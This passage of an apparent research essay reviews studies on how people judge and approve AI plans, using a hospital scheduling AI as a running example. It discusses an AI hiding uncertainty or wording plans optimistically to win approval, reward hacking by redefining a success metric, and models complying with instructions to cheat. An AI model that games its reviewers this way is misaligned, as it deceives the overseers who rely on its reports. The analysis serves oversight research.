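The timing of people's decisions may explain much of the apparent conflict. Dietvorst's participants chose a forecaster before they saw its next forecasts, so they could judge only its record. Participants in the moral studies could see a specific answer when they decided. Landes and colleagues' AI had a terrible record, but people still followed a sensible-looking answer, and seeing that answer even improved their opinion of the AI. A hospital manager who distrusts AI might refuse to buy the scheduling system, yet approve its plans once the hospital has installed it.

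Feedback matters too. Dietvorst's participants saw the model's errors after every forecast, while the drone participants never learned how often the robot was wrong. At the hospital, waiting times are visible much sooner than late diagnoses, so any distrust would mostly come from failed promises about waiting times rather than from harm to patients.

Comparing two opinions may also change how people react. *When humans hesitate, do we trust AI?* describes two experiments in which participants read about an employee who refuses to help a selfish colleague. They accepted a manager's verdict on the refusal equally whether the manager was a human or an AI. When they saw opposing verdicts from a human and an AI, they preferred the AI's only if it approved of the refusal. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that a human's approval looked like an endorsement of revenge while an AI's looked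 impersonal. If people react the same way to verdicts on plans, an AI's approval could weaken a human colleague's objection.

### From taking advice to approving a plan

Following advice is more like approving a plan than rating blame or trust is, because it requires a decision. But the advice experiments mostly measure how much people defer to AI when they already know about the harm. The trolley story described who would die, so participants didn't depend on ChatGPT for that information, whereas a reviewer often has to learn about the victims from the AI's own plan.

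Many of the experiments also asked people for their own answer before showing them the advice. This gave people an answer to defend, and participants in the drone experiment did stick to the answers they were sure of. Before opening the AI's plan, reviewers rarely write down how many scans they would postpone. Without their own number to compare with the plan's, they may find it harder to tell that postponing 400 is too many.

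People can also follow advice in part. Suppose an AI proposes postponing 400 scans, and a reviewer who would have postponed 100 gives the proposal a weight of 0.45. If the reviewer could set the number, they would choose 100 + 0.45 × 300 = 235. If they can only approve or reject the plan, the hospital postpones either 400 scans or none. A reviewer who is only partly persuaded could then authorise far more harm than they think is right, because they consider the full plan better than doing nothing. Sending the plan back for changes avoids this, but it takes more time and effort than approving it.

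People who take advice still have to act on it themselves. Leib's participants had to type in the false number, and the drone participants had to decide whether to fire. A reviewer only has to approve the plan, and the AI carries it out. This difference could make reviewers more cautious, since Bigman and Gray found that people dislike leaving moral decisions to machines. It could also make harm easier to accept because someone else carries it out, as experiments on delegated cheating suggest.

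## Does a promised good result make a harmful plan more acceptable?

A reviewer who doesn't defer to the AI still has to decide whether the promised benefit is worth the harm. If people weigh benefits against harms, reviewers who notice the harm should be less likely to object when the promised benefit is greater.

Psychologists have studied this in several ways that are easy to confuse. *Outcome bias* means judging the quality of a decision by how it turned out, such as praising the hospital's decision to postpone the scans because, a year later, nobody has had a late diagnosis. *Framing* changes the wording but not the facts, as in the two versions of the hospital plan. *Stated effectiveness* is the forecast itself: the AI might promise a 30% fall or a 10% fall, or say that the plan has only an even chance of working.

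A reviewer who approves a plan beforehand can't know how it will turn out, so only framing and stated effectiveness can influence the approval. A reviewer can reasonably change their mind because of a better forecast, provided it is accurate, but changing it because the same facts are worded differently is a mistake.

### Judging a decision by its outcome

Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated outcome bias in 1988 in five studies with undergraduates. In one case, a physician decides to go ahead with a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man. The operation would relieve his pain and lengthen his life expectancy by five years, but 8% of patients die from it. Some students read that the operation succeeded, and others that the man died. They rated the decision better when he lived, although the physician had the same information in both versions. In other studies in the series, students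 thought the decision-maker more competent, or were more willing to let that person decide for them, when the outcome was good. Students who were asked whether outcomes should affect such ratings said they should not.

Bigman and Gray found that participants considered a decision-maker more acceptable when its missile strike succeeded. The participants already knew the result, so outcome bias could explain part of this effect. The finding is therefore weak evidence that a promise of success would have the same effect.

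People may also judge a harmful act more leniently before it happens than afterwards. Nadine Fleischhut, Björn Meder and Gerd Gigerenzer (2017) gave people moral dilemmas in which an action might have a harmful side effect. Participants who knew that the harm had occurred found the action less permissible than those who knew only that it might occur, while those who knew that no harm had followed found it more permissible. The difference appeared only among participants who said that weighing harms and benefits mattered most to them. Reviewers who judge plans this way may therefore be the most likely to approve a plan and then condemn it after it causes harm.

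People tend to say that someone caused a harmful side effect intentionally, but not a helpful one. O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) followed up on this well-known asymmetry in *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots*, comparing good and bad consequences of robot and human actions in seven experiments. When the stories described the robot as if it had a mind, participants held it more responsible for bad consequences than for good ones.

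The researchers then removed the language about the robot's mind and clarified the question about responsibility. The pattern reversed. When the consequences were good, participants gave both robots and humans more praise and saw their actions as more intentional. O'Reilly and colleagues suggest that people assume the best of someone when they read nothing about bad motives. AI plans rarely describe motives either, so reviewers might read them just as charitably. The study did not test this, because participants already knew the consequences when they rated responsibility, intention and praise, and they did not decide whether the robot should act.

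### The same facts in different words

In a classic framing experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1981), participants chose between two government programmes to fight a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One programme had a certain result, and the other was a gamble with the same expected result. 72% of participants chose the certain programme when it was described as saving 200 people, but only 22% did when it was described as letting 400 people die.

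Framing also affects how people judge sacrificial dilemmas. Lewis Petrinovich and Patricia O'Neill (1996) described turning the trolley either as saving five people or as causing one person's death. Participants agreed more with turning it when the description mentioned the people who would be saved.

The best estimate of how much framing affects moral judgment comes from a 2021 meta-analysis by Kelsey McDonald and colleagues, which covers 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. The average effect was d = 0.50 when each person read only one of the two versions. Correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results reduced it to 0.22. Framing therefore affects moral judgments, but probably much less than the famous example suggests.

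As a rough illustration, suppose 60% of reviewers of the hospital plan notice the late diagnoses, and half of those object when the plan puts the harm first. If reviewers' attitudes follow a bell curve and putting the results first has an effect of 0.22, the share of those who notice and object falls from 50% to about 41%, and the plan's chance of passing rises from 70% to 75%. With an effect of 0.50, it rises to about 81%. If the wording also leads fewer reviewers to notice the harm, it rises further.

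These figures may be too high for a plan that states both the benefit and the harm, as both versions of the hospital plan do. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, people who read that 200 would be saved had to work out for themselves that 400 would die. The closest equivalent is a plan that says only that 99.5% of the postponed patients will have no late diagnosis.

Wording also includes tone. Lianshan Zhang and Mei Yin Zhao tested its effect with warm and competent chatbots in *Not warm or cold, but appropriate*, published in *Computers in Human Behavior*. According to PsyPost, 447 people in China first chatted with one of the chatbots about personal stress for around six minutes. They then read a dilemma, with or without lives at stake, and the chatbot either recommended accepting a smaller harm to prevent a larger one or refused to cause harm.

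The chatbot's tone alone did little to change people's view of its moral character. When the stakes were low, people tended to trust the warm chatbot more. They also credited the chatbot with slightly more moral emotion when it accepted harm to one person to save several. Zhang suggests that they saw the recommendation as a sign of concern for the people it would save. A promise to help emergency patients could similarly make the scheduling AI seem caring, even though its plan harms others. But the participants rated trust and the chatbot's apparent moral qualities, and people may not approve a plan just because the AI seems caring.

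### When the sacrifice might not work

Katherine Kortenkamp and Colleen Moore (2014) had 140 college students judge dilemmas in which the consequences were either certain, as in the mine-train story, or uncertain. The students rated killing one person to save many as less appropriate and less moral when the consequences were uncertain.

People seem to object to uncertainty itself when someone has to die for an uncertain benefit. A sacrifice that may fail saves fewer people on average, but a follow-up experiment found that neither this drop in expected results nor a wish to avoid the worst case fully explained the lower ratings.

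If reviewers react in the same way, an AI could win approval by leaving the uncertainty out of its forecasts. Suppose its honest forecast is that emergency waits will fall by between 10% and 50%, most likely 30%. If it writes only "waits will fall by 30%", it hides the uncertainty without improving the plan. No one has tested this with plans, and the effect might be smaller because a late diagnosis is less extreme than a deliberate killing.

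But reviewers may not fully believe the forecast. In seven studies with 968 people, Arseny Ryazanov and colleagues (2018) found that participants replaced the results stated in a dilemma with their own estimates. Even when the story said that an action would certainly work, many people judged it as if it might not, and their estimates affected their moral judgments. A manager who has seen several scheduling reforms fail might expect 10% at best when the AI forecasts 30%. Someone new to the job has less experience to judge the forecast by.

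### Autonomous weapons that make fewer mistakes

Research on autonomous weapons comes closest to testing whether a machine's stated effectiveness makes the harm it causes more acceptable. Once launched, these weapons select and attack targets without further human input. Public opinion about them matters in international law because a treaty provision, the Martens Clause, appeals to the "dictates of public conscience".

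In 2013, the political scientist Charli Carpenter surveyed Americans and found that about 55% opposed these weapons. Most of the military personnel in the survey also opposed them, Carpenter reports in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016).

Michael Horowitz, also a political scientist, thought that people might answer differently if they knew what the weapons could achieve. In survey experiments published in 2016, he repeated a version of Carpenter's question and added scenarios. Americans became much more willing to use autonomous weapons when doing so would protect US troops. Carpenter objected to treating this as a measure of the public conscience, and Horowitz replied in *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016). Both results can be true, because Carpenter's question measured people's general attitude and Horowitz's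 scenarios measured how far a particular benefit could change it. A reviewer's decision is more like Horowitz's scenarios, because a plan always comes with a stated purpose.

*Algorithmic Aversion?*, a later experiment with 999 Americans, measured the effect of a forecast more precisely. A United Nations task force in Nigeria suspects that there is an insurgent training camp in a village. Its commander can attack with a drone that a human pilot controls remotely or with an autonomous drone, and either might mistake civilians for insurgents. Participants chose which drone the commander should use. The researchers varied what they read about the risk of such mistakes:

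| Risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents | Preferred the autonomous drone |
|---|---|
| Not mentioned | 7% |
| The same for both drones | about 13% |
| Slightly lower for the autonomous drone | about 61% |
| Much lower for the autonomous drone | about 66% |

The paper gives the 7% directly, and the other percentages are approximate values calculated from its odds ratios. For example, odds of 0.15 in the second row multiplied by 10.24 give odds of 1.55, or 61%. A small advantage in safety persuaded roughly half of the participants, and a larger one persuaded hardly anyone else. The difference between the last two rows was not statistically significant.

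The advantage had such a large effect partly because people expected the autonomous drone to be worse. In a separate survey, 300 people who had read nothing about the risks estimated that the autonomous drone would misidentify targets about 55% of the time and the piloted one about 37%. People who thought the risks were equal still tended to prefer the pilot. Even when the autonomous drone was much safer, about a third of participants rejected it, which suggests that some people object to a machine choosing whom to kill, however well it chooses. Telling participants that officers would answer for unlawful deaths made no significant difference.

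The effect also appears outside the United States. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, from Peace Research Center Prague, summarises a similar experiment that Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and colleagues ran in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about the risk of mistakes had similar effects in all four countries, although people in China were more supportive overall. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference.

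The drone experiments don't quite show that people accept more harm for a greater benefit. The safer drone did less damage to civilians and no more damage to the insurgents, so participants who chose it were choosing less harm for the same purpose. They also had to choose one of the drones and could not call off the strike. In the hospital, the equivalent would be a choice between two ways of postponing scans, one designed by the AI and one by a manager.

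In *Too Brutal for War* (Herzog, 2026), Americans compared military strikes that differed at random in expected civilian casualties, chance of success and type of weapon. Expected casualties influenced support most, but effectiveness also mattered. People often preferred a strike with a weapon they found acceptable to a more effective or less deadly strike with one they didn't. These results suggest that a promise of success can increase support for a harmful act, but that a promise to harm fewer people is more persuasive, and that neither can fully overcome an objection to the method. The experiment compared weapons in general and did not focus on who or what selects the targets.

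### Listing the harms and benefits

If people approve harmful uses of AI because they think only of the benefits, asking them to consider both sides should change some minds. Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues tested this with about 200 people in *Diverse Perspectives on AI* (2025). Each participant considered one possible use of AI, such as an AI lawyer, schoolteacher or source of medical advice, and said whether anyone should develop it and whether they would use it.

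Participants then wrote down who would benefit from the AI, how someone could misuse it, what could happen if it failed, and what would be good or bad about not having it. They also rated the size of each harm and benefit. When they answered the original questions again, their answers hardly changed.

The clearest exception was an AI lifestyle coach. Support for developing it fell by 0.40 on a scale where −1 means no and 1 means yes. Only 20 people considered the coach, so this equals four of them switching from yes to no. The researchers tested ten uses of AI on several measures, so one or two such results could appear by chance.

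This result is compatible with the weapons experiments, because Mun and colleagues gave participants no new information. People listed harms and benefits they could already think of, and may have taken them into account in their first answer. They had also committed themselves to that answer a few minutes earlier. The drone participants, before they chose, learned a fact that most of them had guessed wrongly. So a hospital reviewer who has already decided to approve the plan may not reconsider after listing its harms, but might after learning that the real number of late diagnoses is twenty.

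Mun and colleagues' main study looked at the reasons given by 197 other participants. Those who gave cost-benefit reasons, such as saving time, were more likely to support developing the AI, while those who gave rule-based reasons, such as that teaching requires a human, were less likely to. Rule-based reasons were most common for the AI schoolteacher, the least accepted of the ten uses, where they made up 30% of the total. It is hard to tell whether the reasoning or the support comes first. People who think in terms of costs and benefits might be easier to persuade with a good forecast, or people who already like an idea might find it easier to talk about its benefits.

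### What makes a use of AI acceptable

A plan can also seem beneficial but be unacceptable for another reason. In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025), 589 Americans each considered 12 uses of AI from a list of 100. They ticked which of five qualities applied to each use: risky, beneficial, dishonest, unnatural or reducing accountability. They then rated how acceptable it was from 1 to 7.

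Together, the five qualities predicted 91.4% of the variation in average acceptability across the 100 uses. Risk and benefit alone predicted most of it (69.6%), but left room for other objections. For example, almost everyone thought that giving an AI false training data to bias its results was dishonest. Participants rated it only 1.5 out of 7 on average, although about 45% thought it would benefit someone.

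Benefit also mattered less when an organisation was using the AI. The researchers estimated how much each quality contributed to acceptability in 40 personal uses, such as relying on AI for dietary advice, and 40 organisational ones, such as using AI to set employees' schedules. This table shows the predicted change in the acceptability rating when 30 percentage points more people tick a quality:

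| Quality | Personal uses | Organisational uses |
|---|---|---|
| Creates benefit | +0.82 | +0.32 (not significant) |
| Is risky | −0.31 | −0.49 |
| Is dishonest | −0.35 | −0.68 |
| Is unnatural | −0.48 | −0.79 |
| Reduces accountability | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.30 |

One explanation could be that the benefits of personal uses go to the user, while an organisation can benefit at other people's expense. Participants also judged organisational uses as members of the public, whereas a hospital manager might care more about the benefit because shorter waits are part of the job.

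The item closest to the hospital example is using AI for triage in emergency departments (deciding who needs treatment first). It scored 3.75, just below the neutral point of 4. Adding 0.32 would take it just above neutral, but the estimates compare different uses of AI, so they don't show how promising a better result for the same use would affect its score.

Some people probably see a use as beneficial because they already approve of it. People who found a use acceptable and people who found it unacceptable largely agreed about which uses were risky (a correlation of 0.69), but hardly agreed about which were beneficial (0.20). When the researchers gave both groups equal weight to remove this kind of bias, the five qualities predicted 46.6% of the variation instead of 91.4%.

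Benefits played a larger role in a German study of 71 AI scenarios by Philipp Brauner and colleagues (2025), which Eriksson and colleagues cite. Perceived benefits influenced people's overall evaluation more than perceived risks did. That study asked how valuable people found various things AI might do or bring about, while Eriksson and colleagues asked whether it was acceptable for people to use AI in certain ways. An overseer has to answer both questions, and might think the shorter waits are very valuable yet find it unacceptable to postpone the scans without telling the patients.

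### A better promise from the scheduling AI

Suppose the hospital's reviewer is undecided, and the AI revises its plan. It could promise more benefit, such as a 50% cut in emergency waits instead of 30%. Or it could compare the plan's harm with the current harm, saying that long emergency waits already lead to three late diagnoses and the new schedule would lead to only two.

The comparison of harms would probably be more persuasive. In the drone experiment, a small safety advantage changed the majority's choice, and in Herzog's experiment casualties mattered more than effectiveness. The comparison also changes the moral question, because the reviewer is now choosing the schedule that harms fewer people rather than trading two patients' health for shorter waits.

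These inferences rest on what members of the public said about weapons, and a reviewer at work might respond differently. The drone participants read that the risk figures came from data on previous operations, and had no reason to think that either drone had supplied them. The hospital's reviewer, however, would get both numbers from the AI whose plan they are judging, and training that rewards attractive forecasts could make those numbers less reliable. The comparison of late diagnoses, which might do more to persuade the reviewer, also takes longer to check than the promise about waiting times.

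## Does approving a plan make people feel responsible for it?

A reviewer who approves the hospital plan helps cause the two late diagnoses. The AI chose which scans to postpone, but the plan could not go ahead without the reviewer's approval. The participants in the mine-train and coma studies did not contribute to the harm in this way.

Having to approve a plan could make reviewers stricter or more lenient. If they feel responsible for the harm, they may judge the plan by the standards they use for human conduct, and their attitudes to machines would matter less. But if working through an AI makes them feel uninvolved, they may approve harm that they would refuse to cause themselves. One recent experiment found signs that people become stricter when reminded of the humans behind a machine. A larger series of experiments found that people behave worse when a machine acts for them.

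### Judging the engineers behind the robot

In *The Alignment Target Problem*, Chen and Xie (2026) repeated the mine-train story with 1,002 American adults, each of whom read one of four versions. One version had a repairman at the switch, and another had a repair robot. A third added that the company's engineers had programmed the robot, and asked about the robot's choice. The last asked whether it was permissible for the engineers to program the robot to divert the train towards the single miner, and whether they should do so.

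| Who participants judged | Diverting is permissible | Should divert |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot that engineers had programmed | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Engineers programming the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

Participants judged the repairman and the robot similarly, as in the American replications by Malle's group. Mentioning the engineers lowered acceptance, whether participants were judging the robot or the engineers.

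Several of these gaps are close to what chance could produce. Researchers usually call a gap significant if its p-value, the probability of seeing a gap at least that large if there were no real difference, is below 0.05. On permissibility, the programmed robot scored lower than the repairman (p = 0.027) and the ordinary robot (p = 0.029), while the engineers' results were close to that threshold (p = 0.050 and 0.053). On what should happen, both the programmed robot (p = 0.008) and the engineers (p = 0.001) scored lower than the ordinary robot, but neither differed significantly from the repairman (p = 0.233 and 0.058).

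The paper reports ten such comparisons, and a strict correction for that number would lower the significance threshold to 0.005. Only the 13.4-point gap between the ordinary robot and the engineers, on the question of what should happen, would still be significant. So there is fairly good evidence that people are less willing to have engineers program the sacrifice than to have a robot make it, but weaker evidence that they are stricter with engineers than with a human at the switch.

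Chen and Xie also used a language model to sort participants' explanations of their answers. Rule-based reasoning rose from 17.3% for the ordinary robot to 26.7% for the engineers, while outcome-based reasoning fell from 72.7% to 60.6%. Most people therefore still based their answers on the number of lives at stake. People who knew more about AI did not answer differently.

The "should" question is probably the better stand-in for approval. Of the 333 people who called the diversion impermissible, 89 said it should happen anyway, so a reviewer might approve a plan they consider wrong. If everyone who answered "should not" would block a plan, the probability that a reviewer who notices the harm objects would be 0.21 for the robot and 0.35 for the engineers. If 60% of reviewers noticed the harm, the plan's chance of passing would be 0.87 using the robot figure and 0.79 using the engineer figure.

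### How far approving resembles programming

Engineers and reviewers both decide in advance, and a machine then carries out the decision. Chen and Xie point out that programmers have time to think, unlike someone standing at the switch, and that people may therefore expect more of them. A reviewer usually has less time than an engineer but more than the person at the switch.

Whether the resemblance goes further depends on why people were stricter about programming. Chen and Xie suggest two explanations, which their data can't separate. One is that programming turns a tragic exception into a rule for every future case. If that is what bothers people, approving a single plan should bother them less. But some plans are also rules. Approving "postpone low-risk scans whenever waits exceed four hours", unlike "postpone low-risk scans this week", commits the hospital to making the same trade repeatedly.

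The other explanation is that people object to giving such decisions to a machine at all. Some participants wrote that a robot has no right to decide who lives, and this theme was most common (12.4%) when participants judged the programmed robot. Human approval might satisfy these people because a person makes the final decision, but perhaps not if the reviewer merely confirms what the AI has already worked out.

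Approving also differs from programming because the engineers put the sacrifice into the robot themselves, whereas the reviewer accepts someone else's idea. The participants were judging engineers they would never meet, and people can be more forgiving of their own approvals than of other people's decisions.

### Cheating through a machine

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) measured people's own behaviour. Its 13 experiments had more than 8,000 participants, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*.

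In the first study, 597 Americans saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for every point reported. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest report earned 35 cents and ten false sixes earned 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves. The others had to leave the reporting to a simple program, which they instructed in one of three ways:

- *Rules.* They entered the number that the program should report for each possible roll.
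- *Training data.* They picked one of three sets of example reports for the program to learn from. The reports in one set were honest, those in another were sometimes too high, and those in the last were always six.
- *A goal.* They set a seven-step dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

| Who reported the rolls | Participants who were honest |
|---|---|
| The participant | 95% |
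| A program following the participant's rules | about 75% |
| A program trained on data the participant chose | about 50% |
| A program given a goal | about 15% |

A second study let 801 people choose whether to delegate. About half did, regardless of how they had to give instructions. Their honesty was almost the same as in the first study.

The 15% figure depends partly on how the researchers counted. With the dial, only people who chose full accuracy counted as honest, so anyone who moved it even one step towards profit counted as a partial cheat. But the pattern also held when the researchers compared the size of the reported rolls. The institute also reports that between a third and a half of the people who cheated with the dial cheated as much as they could.

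### Why a goal makes cheating easier

To cheat with rules, someone has to enter an instruction such as "if the roll is 1, report 6", so they must know they are lying. Someone who turns the dial towards profit only indicates that they want more money, and the program works out which rolls to misreport.

Köbis and colleagues argue that people often pass up a profitable lie because they don't want to seem dishonest to themselves or others. A vague instruction weakens this deterrent because the person can say, even to themselves, that they never asked for false reports. A hospital manager who tells the AI to "get waits down, whatever it takes" is in a similar position if the AI then postpones scans that patients urgently need.

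This explanation fits the order of the results, but the evidence for it is indirect. The researchers asked participants about their moral emotions and found no clear pattern. Deniability also doesn't easily explain why honesty fell from 95% to 75% among people who wrote rules, which the researchers had not expected. Those participants spelled out every false report and still cheated more than people who did the reporting themselves. People may be more willing to cheat when a machine does the reporting, even if they have to give it explicit instructions.

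An additional study by the same team supports this. Participants chose an agent after seeing a series of its past reports, and they preferred dishonest agents. They were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. They could see the dishonesty, as they could in a clearly written plan, but they did not have to ask the agent to be dishonest.

People may also use an AI to avoid responsibility for being selfish. In *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, participants decided how much money to give someone else and could involve an AI in the decision. Those who involved it gave less. This was probably not because selfish people chose the AI, since generous people involved it more often. Participants who considered the AI more responsible were also more likely to use it.

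### An assistant that rarely refuses

Köbis and colleagues also tested instructions in ordinary language, the kind the scheduling AI takes. In a study with 390 people, participants wrote instructions for both a human and an AI to report die rolls on their behalf. Participants said that about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating, which is roughly the rate for written rules and far below the rate for the dial. They did not ask the AI to cheat significantly more often than the human.

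The researchers then used a tax game. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and had to declare their income, and 35% of what they declared went to the Red Cross, so cheating cost the charity money. On average, they wanted the AI to declare 82.9% of their income and the human to declare 85.0%, a small but statistically significant difference.

Humans and machines differed much more in whether they obeyed. The institute gives these figures for instructions to cheat as much as possible:

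| Task | Humans who complied | GPT-4 runs that complied |
|---|---|---|
| Die rolls | 42% | 93% |
| Tax | 26% | 61% |

The humans earned a bonus for following instructions, so those who refused gave up money. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 also mostly obeyed. Reminding the models that dishonesty is wrong helped less than adding an explicit ban on misreporting at the end of the user's instructions. All four models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may refuse more often.

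This difference gives the reviewer a larger role. A hospital manager who tells a human scheduler to postpone urgent scans has to persuade the scheduler, who may refuse. If an AI obeys the same order, the reviewer may be the only person who can prevent the delay. If the manager is also the reviewer, nobody else has to agree.

### Who gets the blame

Other people may hold a reviewer responsible even if the reviewer feels uninvolved. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, told British and American participants about a human and an AI who together steal money by hacking bank accounts. The researchers varied who gave the order and how specific it was. Participants rated the blame for each from 0 to 100:

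| What happened | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The human asked for money, and the AI chose to hack | 50 | 74 |
| The human told the AI to hack | 87 | 47 |
| The AI told the human to hack, and the human did | 87 | 57 |
| The AI asked for money, and the human chose to hack | 94 | 26 |

Someone who only sets a goal gets much less blame than someone who also specifies the means. The dial in the die-roll study may therefore have protected participants from other people's judgment, as well as giving them a comfortable excuse.

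A reviewer falls between the two middle rows. The reviewer accepts the AI's method, like the human who followed the AI's suggestion, and leaves the AI to carry it out, like the human who ordered the hack. In both cases, participants put most of the blame on the human. Carro and Lagnado did not test approval, but their results suggest that a manager who signs a plan listing the postponed scans can't expect others to put most of the blame on the AI.

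More detail about the AI system can reduce how much people blame the user. When the researchers described the AI as a language model that directed a separate tool, blame for a user who had only asked for money fell from 50 to 28. Adding a developer who had skipped safety tests also reduced blame for this user. Describing the AI as two parts did not reduce blame for a user who had ordered the hack.

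*In the loop, out of sync*, a conference abstract, describes a case closer to the hospital plan. A triage AI wrongly classifies a patient as low priority, and the patient dies. In the first of two experiments (260 participants), a nurse either had to authorise each of the AI's decisions, could step in when necessary, or had no control once the system was running. Participants held the nurse about equally responsible in the first two conditions, and far less responsible when the nurse had no control. How responsible they held the AI hardly changed across the three conditions.

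The second experiment, with 520 people, also varied whether the system responded to the reasons that matter in triage and whether anyone properly understood its limits. When these safeguards were missing, participants held the hospital's board and IT staff more responsible, but they didn't hold the nurse any less responsible. People might likewise hold someone who reviews the scheduling AI's plans no less responsible for having had to work with a badly designed system.

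These ratings show what a reviewer could expect if the plan goes wrong, but not whether expecting it makes anyone read the plan more carefully.

### How responsible people feel

People sometimes hold a human more responsible for a mistake when the human's teammate is an AI. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with about 1,800 people in total. Participants read about a two-member bank team that had made a harmful mistake with loans, such as discriminating against applicants, and nobody knew which member was at fault. Participants then divided the responsibility between the two members on a 100-point slider. The human's share was between 7 and 14 points higher when the other member was an AI than when it was another human.

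This also happened when participants imagined being the human on the team. In the first study, they gave themselves 47.8 points with an AI partner and 40.8 with a human one. Participants saw the AI as less free to make its own decisions, which statistically accounted for a little under half of the effect in the study that measured it. The researchers did not preregister the studies, and participants faced no consequences for accepting blame for an imaginary mistake.

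Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, used a setup closer to an approval screen. They had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, such as bad weather. Each time, the screen listed six possible actions, and an AI greyed out those it judged unsafe. Participants had seven seconds to choose an available action or reject them all. Depending on their group, they had six, four, two or one to choose from. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash.

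People who had only one option felt less responsible for the crash than everyone else. They also felt they had contributed less to it and understood less about it, but they did not hold the developer more responsible. Having two options instead of six made no significant difference, so a small amount of choice was enough to keep people feeling responsible.

Most approval screens offer one plan to accept or reject, like the single-action version of the drone task. Participants given that version rejected the action in only about 3% of decisions. But rejecting it meant doing nothing, which could not save the drone, and the AI's choice had been right in all nine earlier emergencies. A hospital reviewer has a real alternative, because rejecting the plan keeps 400 scans on schedule, but a manager who has promised shorter waits and has no other plan may not see it that way.

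The loan and drone studies both fit the idea that people feel responsible when they think they could have acted differently, although their results seem to conflict. The loan scenario did not describe the AI as limiting the human's choices, whereas the drone study's single-action screen gave participants almost no choice.

The responsibility people report may also differ from what they sense. *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025) describes an experiment in which military cadets played drone operators and decided whether to attack when civilians might be harmed. The cadets reported less responsibility when they worked with an AI, but an indirect measure of their sense of control rose in the morally difficult situations.

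### Moral engagement with artificial agents

Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*. Their meta-analysis covers experiments in which people dealt with either a human or an equally capable artificial partner, such as a chatbot or robot. People showed less moral engagement with artificial partners, as measured by moral acts, moral intentions and feelings of guilt. The effect was −0.38 on a scale similar to d (95% confidence interval −0.48 to −0.27). It came from only eight studies, but their results were unusually consistent.

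However, people felt practically the same control over events with both kinds of partner (an effect of 0.01, from nine studies). If reviewers are less morally engaged when they work with an AI, the main reason is probably not that they feel the machine has taken over.

The result may also have limited relevance to harmful plans. Many studies of this kind measure how people treat the partner, for example whether they share money with it, and being less considerate towards a chatbot may hurt nobody. The hospital's reviewer deals with an AI, but it is patients who could suffer. Lower moral engagement with the AI would matter most if it extended to third parties like these patients, as it may have done in the tax game, where the Red Cross bore the cost.

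### What an approval screen resembles

Chen and Xie's participants judged strangers over a death and had nothing to gain, while Köbis and colleagues' participants made their own decisions and earned a few cents from lying. Like the second group, a manager who reviews the scheduling plan makes a personal decision and has something to gain, since shorter waits make the manager look good. People's strictness towards engineers may therefore not carry over to the manager's own approvals.

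But a plan can be much more explicit than a dial. The manager starts with a goal, such as shorter emergency waits, and the AI returns a method. Suppose the screen reads:

> Postpone follow-up scans for 400 low-risk patients. Two late diagnoses are likely.

Approving this is like signing a completed set of rules. The manager can no longer claim to have asked only for shorter waits, and anyone who reads the record later can see what the manager accepted. Now suppose it reads:

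> Rebalance scanner capacity to cut emergency waits by 30%.

Approving this is closer to turning the dial a second time. The person formally authorises the harm but doesn't have to acknowledge it. Permission prompts that show a command but not its effects give developers a similar excuse.

Even with the explicit screen, reviewers may approve cheating they would not do themselves, because about a quarter of the people who wrote rules for the die-roll program still cheated. But those people wrote the rules themselves, and nobody has tested what happens when the machine writes them. Researchers could take people who turned the dial towards profit, show them the resulting instructions ("if the roll is 1, report 6") and ask for their approval. If most refused, seeing the method would have restored some of the restraint they lost when using the dial. If most approved, a clearly written plan would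 do little to stop a reviewer who already wants the result.

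## What happens when an AI is trained on approval of its plans

A manager who approves the scheduling plan is making a decision about 400 scans. If the AI's developer also trains it on that decision, the decision affects the plans the AI writes later. The AI gradually learns what reviewers approve. If plans with slightly more optimistic descriptions are approved slightly more often, training can lead the AI to usually describe its plans that way.

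Many developers train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate the AI's outputs, or pick the better of two. Because nobody can rate every output, developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the ratings. They adjust the AI to produce outputs with higher predicted ratings, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. The ratings don't include people's reasons, so an approval from a reviewer who missed the late diagnoses counts as much as one from a reviewer who weighed them.

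### Rewarding a forecast instead of a result

When an agent works in several steps, developers can reward each step. Ordinary reinforcement learning then trains the agent to maximise the total over the whole task:

value of an action = reward now + expected rewards from all later steps

Ordinary training credits earlier actions with later rewards, which teaches the agent to plan ahead but can also teach it to set up a trick early and benefit from it later. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when an agent earns a high reward in a way its designer would not want. Suppose the scheduling AI proposes in January that a diagnosis should count as late only after a six-month delay. In March it postpones scans, and its record looks excellent because few delays meet the new definition. Ordinary training would credit the January proposal with the March reward.

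Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed a way to prevent this. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, named it "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Training ignores all later rewards, which makes it myopic, and adds an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task:

value of an action = reward now + approval now

Under MONA, the reward for the January proposal depends only on what the reviewer thinks of it in January. If the new definition looks no more useful than the old one, the AI gains nothing by proposing it, even if the reviewer doesn't detect the trick.

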